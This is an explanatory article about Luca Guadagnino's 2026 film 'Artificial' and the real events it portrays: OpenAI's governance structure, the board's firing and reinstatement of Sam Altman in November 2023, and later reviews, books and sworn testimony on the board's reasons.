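# "Artificial", Luca Guadagnino's 2026 film about Sam Altman and OpenAI

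## The film, the company and the people it portrays

*Artificial* is a 2026 comedy drama about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Luca Guadagnino, the Italian director of *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, made it from a script by Simon Rich, a humorist and former *Saturday Night Live* writer. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. Yura Borisov, an Oscar nominee for *Anora*, plays Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and voted to fire him in November 2023. The film runs for 140 minutes and has a score by Damon Albarn of the band Blur. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* calls it a "dramedy", whereas Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, reads it as straight-faced horror.

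The film had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival, in Alice Tully Hall, on 5 October 2026. The London Film Festival showed it on 11 October, in what its organizer, the British Film Institute (BFI), billed as the international premiere, the first screening outside the film's home country. Screen Daily reported that Neon, an American distributor, acquired the worldwide rights in late June after Amazon MGM Studios dropped the film. It opens in the United States on 25 December 2026, at first only in select theaters according to Creepy Catalog's *Andrew Garfield Morphs into OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. It opens in the United Kingdom and Ireland on 22 January 2027, according to The Movie Waffler's *First Trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s ARTIFICIAL, Starring Andrew Garfield*. Until Christmas, accounts of what happens on screen come from critics and others who attended early screenings.

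By those accounts, the story covers two decades, and Altman is absent for the first part. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, describes an opening in Toronto in 2003, when the 17-year-old Sutskever enters the laboratory of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and future Nobel laureate, and impresses him enough to become his research partner. They study artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Their work takes them to Google, where, in Yorke's summary, a senior executive cannot see how the company would make money from AI. Altman and Elon Musk then court Sutskever for a new venture. Once OpenAI exists, Altman pushes it to grow at the expense of its founding ideals. According to The A.V. Club, the drama lies in Sutskever's decision whether to stand up to Altman, who has been his loudest supporter. The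 climax is the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

Cheshire thinks a newcomer can follow the story without preparation, despite the bursts of technical jargon. The events are harder to judge, because they depend on an unusual legal arrangement in which the directors of a charity could dismiss the head of a business worth tens of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI and its board

Altman, Musk, Sutskever, the software engineer Greg Brockman and other researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015. (Cheshire's review gives 2016.) They set it up as a nonprofit research laboratory because they reasoned that an organization with no duty to earn a return could put the public interest first, and they said they would share much of their work openly. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, a shortfall that largely explains how the company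 later changed.

OpenAI's stated purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits everyone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. This vagueness mattered at OpenAI because Microsoft's license to the company's technology covered only systems that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's directors were to decide when the company had reached it. At least on paper, the board could therefore vote to shut Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, out of the company's most valuable product.

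Training large neural networks took more computing power than donations could pay for. In March 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit company under the nonprofit so that it could take money from investors and give its staff a financial stake. OpenAI called the structure "capped-profit". The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said it expected lower multiples for later investors. Anything the company earned beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

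OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the profit-making company, so the nonprofit's directors governed both. Investors and employees had a claim on profits but no say in who sat on the board. OpenAI warned investors in writing that they might lose everything, that the company might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose new directors and could remove existing ones. Their duty was to the mission, which was meant to benefit humanity rather than the investors. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman held no shares directly and lacked the large block of voting stock that usually lets a founder defeat a hostile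 board.

Microsoft had the most to lose of any investor under these rules. It put in $1 billion in 2019, added more in 2021 and announced a much larger multi-year commitment in January 2023; press reports put the total at about $13 billion. In exchange it received a minority stake, widely reported as a right to 49 percent of the company's profits up to a cap, along with the license and the business of supplying OpenAI's computing. It had no board seat and no vote, but it had practical leverage because OpenAI's models ran on its machines and it was rich enough to hire anyone who left.

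For several years these arrangements interested few people outside the field. Then, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation, as a free "research preview". Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within about two months, faster growth than any earlier consumer application. The directors, who had joined the board of a research organization, now oversaw one of the best-known companies in the world, and there were fewer of them than before. Three had left during 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. The board had not replaced them. In November 2023 it had six members:

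- Greg Brockman, chair of the board and president of OpenAI
- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor held a stake in it. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four on the six-seat board, so they needed one of the three insiders to join them. Sutskever did, and the board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. It agreed to his return on 21 November, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats as part of the outcome (Fortune, 2025).

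OpenAI has restructured since the events in the film's boardroom scenes. In October 2025 it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept a stake and the right to appoint the directors.

### The people and the actors

Four of the seven main figures below worked at OpenAI when the board fired Altman. Musk and Dario Amodei had left years before, and Hinton never worked there.

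| Person | Position in November 2023 | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder, chief executive and director of OpenAI | Andrew Garfield |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist and director of OpenAI | Yura Borisov |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer of OpenAI; briefly interim chief executive after the firing | Monica Barbaro |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president of OpenAI; chair of its board until the firing | Cooper Hoffman |
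| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and the new AI company xAI; co-founder and early funder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018 | Ike Barinholtz |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Retired University of Toronto professor who had left Google in May 2023 and was warning in public about AI | Mark Rylance |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company; former head of research at OpenAI | Will Angus |

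Sutskever is the least famous of the central figures, although he had a much higher standing among scientists than Altman. He was born in Russia, grew up in Jerusalem and then moved to Canada. The film mentions this background only in passing, according to *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026). In 2012 he, Hinton and another of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky, built a neural network that beat every rival in a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That result persuaded much of the industry to take neural networks seriously, and Google bought the small company the three had formed. Recruiting Sutskever from Google in 2015 gave OpenAI a scientific reputation before it had produced anything.

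Hinton's part in the real history was mostly as Sutskever's doctoral supervisor. He spent a decade at Google and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, a year after the events at OpenAI. Yorke sees Rylance's character and Barbaro's Murati as voices of reason in the film. Murati, who ran the teams that turned OpenAI's research into products, became interim chief executive on the day of the firing. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, replaced her within days. Murati and Sutskever have since left OpenAI to start their own AI companies.

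Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016, led much of its research and left at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues who left with him founded Anthropic, which presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety and is now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Musk had broken with OpenAI earlier, after disagreements over who should control it, and he started xAI in 2023.

Some of the supporting characters are harder to identify. Chris O'Dowd plays the doubtful Google executive, whom Yorke identifies only as "John". Jason Schwartzman has a small role as a disgruntled technology innovator who warns Sutskever in a monologue about the danger of letting AI get out of control. That description comes from the film blog World of Reel, which had a second-hand account of a private screening in April 2026. Guadagnino was still finishing the film two months later, so the scene may have changed.

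Cooper Koch, Billie Lourd and Zosia Mamet are also in the cast, but neither festival listed them when it announced the film. The New York announcement, which appears in full in Awards Radar's *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Will Have Its World Premiere* (2026), gives roles only for Garfield, Borisov and Rylance, and the BFI's lists the leading actors without their roles. Neither announcement mentions Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo, three of the four people who voted against Altman.

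## The five days in November 2023

The events behind the film's climax began on Thursday, 16 November, when Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held a secret video call of about 15 minutes and voted, one at a time, to dismiss Altman. They excluded Altman and Brockman because they expected Altman to rally his allies if he found out in time. Their outside lawyer advised them to limit their public statements about the decision. The New York Times based this account on interviews with more than 25 people, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the article, as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. All times below are Pacific.

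### Friday: the firing

Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night and asked to talk at noon the next day. Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, joined the video call from his hotel and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever read a statement saying the board was firing Altman, according to the Deccan Herald's *Five days of chaos*, another New York Times reprint. Altman asked how he could help, and the directors wanted him to support an interim chief executive. He agreed but changed his mind within hours.

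That evening Brockman described what happened next in a post, which *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (Axios, 2023) reprints in full. Sutskever texted him at 12:19 pm and sent a link to a video call at 12:23. On the call, Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but that the directors wanted him to stay at the company. OpenAI announced the firing at around the same time. Murati had known since the night before, and the rest of the management team found out after the call. A person familiar with the events told Axios that Microsoft had a minute's notice.

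In the announcement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him. It said the decision followed a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of anything Altman had concealed or misstated. The board made Murati interim chief executive with immediate effect and promised a formal search for a permanent one. Brockman was to give up the chair and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted that three senior researchers also left, among them Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

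Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, phoned Murati to ask for the board's reasons, but she had none to give. He then called D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no and spoke only in general terms.

The directors fared worse with OpenAI's own managers. That afternoon they told about 15 executives, gathered in a conference room, by phone that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, objected that the directors' duty could not include letting the company die. Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." This was a defensible reading of the directors' duty to the mission, but a poor way to win over people whose jobs depended on the company. The executives said they would all leave unless the directors resigned that night.

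### The weekend: talks and a third chief executive

Just before 8 am on Saturday, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman, who had flown home to San Francisco, and asked him to help steady the company. Customers were considering switching suppliers, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Later that morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the board had not acted over malfeasance or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called the matter a "breakdown in communication". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) reproduced the memo.

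More than two dozen supporters set up laptops in Altman's kitchen and living room that day to campaign for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could not continue as interim chief executive. Judging by the time stamps on a page of The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, reporters knew by 3:47 pm that investors were trying to have Altman reinstated. Time, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said that Nadella led this effort, with Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global Management as allies. Nadella also suggested that Altman could come to Microsoft instead, which gave him an alternative while he negotiated.

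The directors were willing to consider Altman's return if new board members could keep him in check. Both sides soon agreed on Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who also helped them negotiate. Meanwhile the board looked for another interim chief executive in case the talks failed.

Altman's side gave the directors until 10 am on Sunday to resign. Altman went to OpenAI's office expecting to hear that he would be reinstated, and posted a photograph of himself with a guest badge, which he promised never to wear again, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman. The three independent directors spent the day in online meetings from their homes. Altman's side proposed new board members, including Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware. The two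 sides could not agree on names, on whether Altman should get his own seat back, or on whether a law firm should review his leadership.

Altman and the directors also disagreed about what to tell the public. Altman wanted a statement that cleared him of wrongdoing, and the directors refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). At one point he offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying to remove one of them. The board worried that if he apologized only for that incident, people would think it was the only reason for the firing.

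That evening the talks collapsed. The directors told Murati that Emmett Shear would replace her, and Sutskever told the staff. Shear had publicly favored slowing the development of advanced AI. When he called a staff meeting that night, only about a dozen people came, and others posted middle-finger emojis on the company's messaging system. Just before midnight Nadella announced on X that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Microsoft's copy of the post, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), is dated 19 November.

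Shear (2023) introduced himself publicly in a post at 1:01 am on Monday. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) printed the full post, in which he planned to spend his first 30 days hiring an independent investigator, listening to employees, partners and customers, and rebuilding the management team. Although the board had just appointed him, he wrote that the process and communications around the firing had been "handled very badly".

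### Monday: the employees' letter

At 4:30 am a frightened employee woke D'Angelo by phone and told him that the company would collapse unless he resigned within half an hour. A few hours later, hundreds of employees had made a similar demand in writing. TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign* gives an early count of the signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

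In their letter to the board, the signers wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their complaint that the board replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, even though the company's leaders had worked with it around the clock on a solution. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces their demands word for word. They wanted every director to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, the signers "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. According to the Times account in the Deccan Herald, OpenAI's executives orchestrated the letter.

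Sutskever signed the letter, calling for the resignation of a board on which he still sat, three days after telling Altman that he was fired. In a post on X that morning, he said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI. Time attributed the reversal to pressure from staff and a tearful meeting with Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, whose wedding Sutskever had conducted at OpenAI's office in 2019. The Times described him as stone-faced when she pleaded with him in the lobby on Sunday night, so if her appeal moved him, it did so later.

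The other three directors refused to back down. They were appalled that Altman's side was encouraging a mutiny, and they wondered whether it was even legal, because the employees had contracts with the company, not with its chief executive. Microsoft increased the pressure the same day by offering all OpenAI staff jobs at similar pay. Nadella made clear that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying that "surprises are bad". Shear also threatened to resign unless the directors who had hired him gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

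### Tuesday: the terms of Altman's return

D'Angelo and Altman talked directly on Tuesday, and a proposal to put Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, on the board ended the deadlock. The Times first reported that Altman's allies had offered Summers, Taylor and D'Angelo together, but its later reconstruction credits D'Angelo with suggesting Summers. The outgoing directors thought Summers was independent and experienced enough to stand up to Altman. Once Summers was on the list of proposed directors, Altman gave up his demand for a board seat and accepted an investigation. Nobody wanted the fight to continue into Thanksgiving, which was that Thursday.

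OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" that night, as 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* recorded. Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms in messages to staff on 29 November:

- Altman came back as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat.
- Taylor became chair of a new initial board, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other members.
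- Microsoft received a non-voting observer on the board.
- A committee of the board would oversee an independent review of the events. On 8 December Taylor named two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

Murati returned to her job as chief technology officer. Shear, who had barely started gathering evidence, posted on Tuesday night that he was "deeply pleased" with the outcome (Fortune, 2023). The nonprofit kept legal control of the company.

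The directors had therefore won some of what they had asked for on Sunday, but they had lost completely on the main question, whether Altman should run OpenAI. One person told Bloomberg that they had pushed for D'Angelo to stay partly so that someone on the new board would remember what had happened.

### Why the board lost

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could formally have held out even after Sutskever changed sides, because they had three of the four remaining board seats and no investor could vote them out. But they could not run OpenAI without its staff, and by Monday night almost all of the staff had threatened to leave.

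Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. When the board fired him, he was arranging for them to sell some of their equity, and the firing put the deal in doubt. The planned sale was for up to $1 billion of shares and valued the company at $86 billion, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets. Time reported that this was about triple the company's value six months earlier. None of these reports establishes how much the money influenced individual signers, who were also motivated by loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence.

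Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign credible. People who walk out together usually have to find new jobs one by one, but OpenAI's staff could have kept their managers, their pay and the same amount of computing power. Microsoft had begun preparing offer letters and lining up immigration lawyers for employees on work visas. Nadella preferred to see Altman back at OpenAI but was willing to accept either result. If the directors refused to yield, they risked governing a company with almost no employees. It is unclear whether all 747 signers would have left, since they had written only that they "may" resign, and the deal came before they had to decide. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

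The directors made all this easier by refusing to explain themselves. Nadella gave Altman Microsoft's support once he felt sure there had been no malfeasance, and D'Angelo's answer on Friday had given him little reason to think otherwise. Lightcap's memo, written after several conversations with the board, gave the staff the same impression. A specific example of dishonesty might have changed some minds, but it might also have exposed the people who had complained about Altman. Bloomberg's sources said that employees had approached the directors warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. One person told Bloomberg that the directors had not expected so many employees to side with Altman so quickly.

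*One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarizes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Toner also said that a company lawyer had pressured her to resign. The lawyer told her that if she did not resign at once, she would breach her fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the organization's interest, because the firing might bring the company down. Toner called this an intimidation tactic.

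### The explanations that circulated in 2023

The board would not elaborate on "not consistently candid", so many people assumed that the directors had acted over AI safety. Fortune (2023) reported that, within a day, anonymous sources had put safety at the center of the dispute. The directors' backgrounds made this plausible. Sutskever had formed a team in July to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, publicly blamed the firing on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

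These facts show what the directors worried about, but a statement of why they voted to fire Altman would be stronger evidence. Lightcap, Shear and Toner all denied that safety was the reason, though their denials deserve different weight. Lightcap had no vote and belonged to a leadership team that wanted Altman back. Shear had asked the directors for their reasons before taking the job, but he ruled out only a "specific disagreement on safety", not a more general unease. Toner had voted for the firing, and she told the Journal that the issue was trust.

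A related theory was that Altman was bringing products to market too fast. It was based largely on Sutskever's remark at a staff meeting that the firing was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that Altman was moving too quickly, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Fortune (2023) called the tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial power a leading early theory. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking told the Times that some of them saw ChatGPT's success as at odds with building safe AI. But Shear wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, and Toner denied on X that the directors had wanted to slow the company down.

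The most dramatic explanation for Altman's dismissal appeared after he had returned. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two anonymous sources who said several researchers had written to the directors, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), a model that could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. Some people at OpenAI thought this might be a step toward AGI. The reporters never saw the letter, its writers did not respond to them, and they could not verify what Q* could do. Even their sources called the letter one item in a longer list of grievances. This is weak evidence that the board was stopping a dangerous invention, though the story was more plausible because Altman had spoken of a recent advance at OpenAI the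 day before his dismissal.

Personal distrust was the best-supported explanation. The board's own statement pointed to it, and by December reporters had found specific quarrels behind it. The directors had feuded for more than a year, notably over who should fill the empty seats, according to New York Times reporting excerpted by Willison (2023). In October Toner and colleagues at Georgetown published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a product release and criticized the rush that followed ChatGPT. Altman complained to her that the paper could cause problems while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. He then spoke to other directors about removing her. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he misrepresented the directors' views to one another, and that he quoted McCauley as saying, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley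 denied having wanted Toner removed. The directors saw a pattern of manipulation in Altman's conduct.

Some board members also thought that Altman had not told them everything about an AI chip project he was discussing with investors in the Middle East. They were uneasy that he was raising money for OpenAI and for personal ventures, including a drug development startup, at the same time. Sutskever resented that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October. A few senior leaders had also gone to the board that autumn and accused Altman of psychological abuse and of setting employees against each other, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*.

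Most of this came from anonymous people who knew the directors' side. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account of Altman's conversations about Toner "significantly differs" from his recollection, and Sutskever's lawyer denied a report that Sutskever had threatened to quit. Toner confirmed the lack of trust on the record but declined to describe the incidents behind it. The memo criticizing Altman that Sutskever had prepared for the independent directors was still secret at the end of 2023, and no one involved had yet testified about it under oath.

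## What later documents and testimony showed about the board's reasons

At the end of 2023 there were still two serious explanations for the firing. The directors might have stopped believing what Altman told them, or they might have thought he was building and selling AI faster than was safe. These could both be partly true, but directors who distrusted Altman would have collected examples of false statements and could have let OpenAI continue at the same speed under someone else, while those who wanted to slow the company down would have fought him over particular models and release dates. Since then, a law firm has questioned the participants, and most of them have testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

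### The WilmerHale review, March 2024

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation Altman had agreed to as part of his return. According to OpenAI, which announced the results in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at complaints about management and governance that had reached the old board and at others they found themselves. As a private firm, WilmerHale could not compel anyone to answer.

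WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to the firing. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners. It found that the directors had expected Altman's removal to ease problems within the company's management and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. The firm also criticized them for acting hurriedly, giving no notice to the parties most affected, and neither making a full inquiry nor letting Altman respond to their concerns. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

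The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It also elected three more directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI published only a summary of the review (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor, the chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust".

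WilmerHale's published conclusions support Altman less than the board's vote of confidence might suggest. The firm found that the announcement of 17 November, with its phrase "not consistently candid", accurately gave the directors' reasons. So the directors did believe that Altman had misled them, but OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether they were right. The remark that his conduct did not require removal does little to settle whether the dismissal was justified, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to.

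### Toner's account, May 2024

Toner had told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that the issue was trust, without describing any incidents. She described several in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She was not under oath, and she had lost her seat in the affair, but her claims were specific enough for others to confirm or deny:

- Altman did not tell the board in advance that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT, and the directors learned of it on Twitter.
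- He did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name.
- He gave them "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked.
- Two executives told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots and documents to support their complaints.

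Toner did not name the executives. She also said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, which would make the signatures on the staff letter less reliable evidence of what they thought of him.

Taylor responded that OpenAI was disappointed to see Toner return to the subject. In a reply in The Economist, he and Summers wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement", and they repeated the firm's list of excluded motives. But Toner's main charge was that Altman had given the directors false or incomplete information, some of it about safety procedures. She had not said that the board fired him over a dangerous product. Taylor and Summers did not answer her main charge, because WilmerHale's list covers statements to investors, customers and business partners but not to the board.

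### The books by Hagey and Hao, 2025

In May 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, and the journalist Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI. Both books relied heavily on interviews with insiders.

Hagey had described the firing in a Journal article that March. She wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for the board's makeup to change so that it could replace Altman, and that he was astounded by the employees' anger because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever later confirmed the first claim under oath but disputed the second. He said he had not expected employees to cheer, only that they would not "feel strongly either way". He also said he had never spoken to Hagey for the article.

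Hao put more weight on safety. In an Atlantic article adapted from her book and based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, she wrote that shortly before the firing Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency", as quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". By then the directors had discovered that Altman had not been open with them about a range of issues, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviews new models before OpenAI releases them.

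Fortune (2025), summarizing excerpts from the book, traced Sutskever's alarm to the success of ChatGPT, which set off a rush for funding that he could not control and that strengthened Altman's position. The excerpts also describe Sutskever's talk of a bunker to protect OpenAI's scientists when AGI arrived, which shows that he took the dangers seriously. Hao's reporting does not establish that the other three directors voted for the same reason. The remark about the button could reflect fear of AGI or distrust of Altman, because it concerns his character as much as the technology.

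### Sutskever's deposition, October 2025

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. The public part of Sutskever's testimony, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, is the fullest account by anyone who voted to fire Altman. His answers gave some support both to Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and to OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, who wanted to show that the directors had acted on thin evidence.

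#### The memo

Sutskever wrote on the first page of his 52-page memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had already told the independent directors this in conversation. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, and he wrote the memo to accompany the screenshots. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

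Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in an email that would disappear after being read, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did much of its other material. Eddy went through the allegations, asking where each one came from and whether Sutskever had checked it.

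| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, repeating a conversation with Lightcap | Did not ask Lightcap |
| Altman misled Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Did not ask Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Pages that included Murati's own written review of Altman | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been in meetings between the two |
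| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own dealings with Altman | Had direct knowledge of what Altman told him |

The claim about Y Combinator reached the directors at third hand, and Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, has denied that the firm fired Altman. Sutskever said that he "fully believed" what Murati told him and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the others. In the memo he suggested that the directors interview several people, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether they had interviewed any of them. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

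He also agreed with some of WilmerHale's criticism of the process. He said the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. WilmerHale had interviewed him, but he said he was too far removed from its investigation to judge whether it was sound.

#### The timing

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for "at least a year" before the vote. He would not call this planning, since removal was not feasible for most of that time. It became feasible when several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were, in his words, no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Taken literally, "at least a year" puts the start of his doubts in or before November 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. The Q* research advance, which Reuters connected with the firing, came much too late to have started those doubts.

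During the dispute over Toner's October 2023 paper, according to people close to the directors who spoke to Bloomberg, Altman misrepresented the directors' views while trying to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish the paper, that he discussed her possible departure with Altman, and that at one point he supported it. Altman therefore did not invent Sutskever's opposition to her, but this does not settle whether Altman misquoted McCauley.

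#### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever also testified in the deposition that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

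Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the proposal. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Press reports in 2023 had said Amodei turned the board down. Both accounts end with no deal, but in Sutskever's, Anthropic showed more interest at first.

This is the best evidence in the deposition for a safety motive, because Anthropic emphasizes safety, but it is indirect. The directors had already fired Altman, their interim chief executive was working to bring him back, and they urgently needed someone who could run the company. They might have welcomed a takeover by Anthropic to solve that problem, whatever their reasons for Thursday's vote.

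Sutskever also disagreed with Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. This disagreement explains his change of sides better than the emotional scenes that newspapers described at the time.

#### How far to trust him

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which gives him a possible motive to think badly of Altman. But by calling OpenAI's chief executive a liar, he also risked lowering the value of his own shares. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to court records described in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He still had a stake when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal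 fees.

### The New Yorker investigation, April 2026

In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions by Altman, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley. Three months later, just before the trial, The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article was 16,000 words long, according to the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

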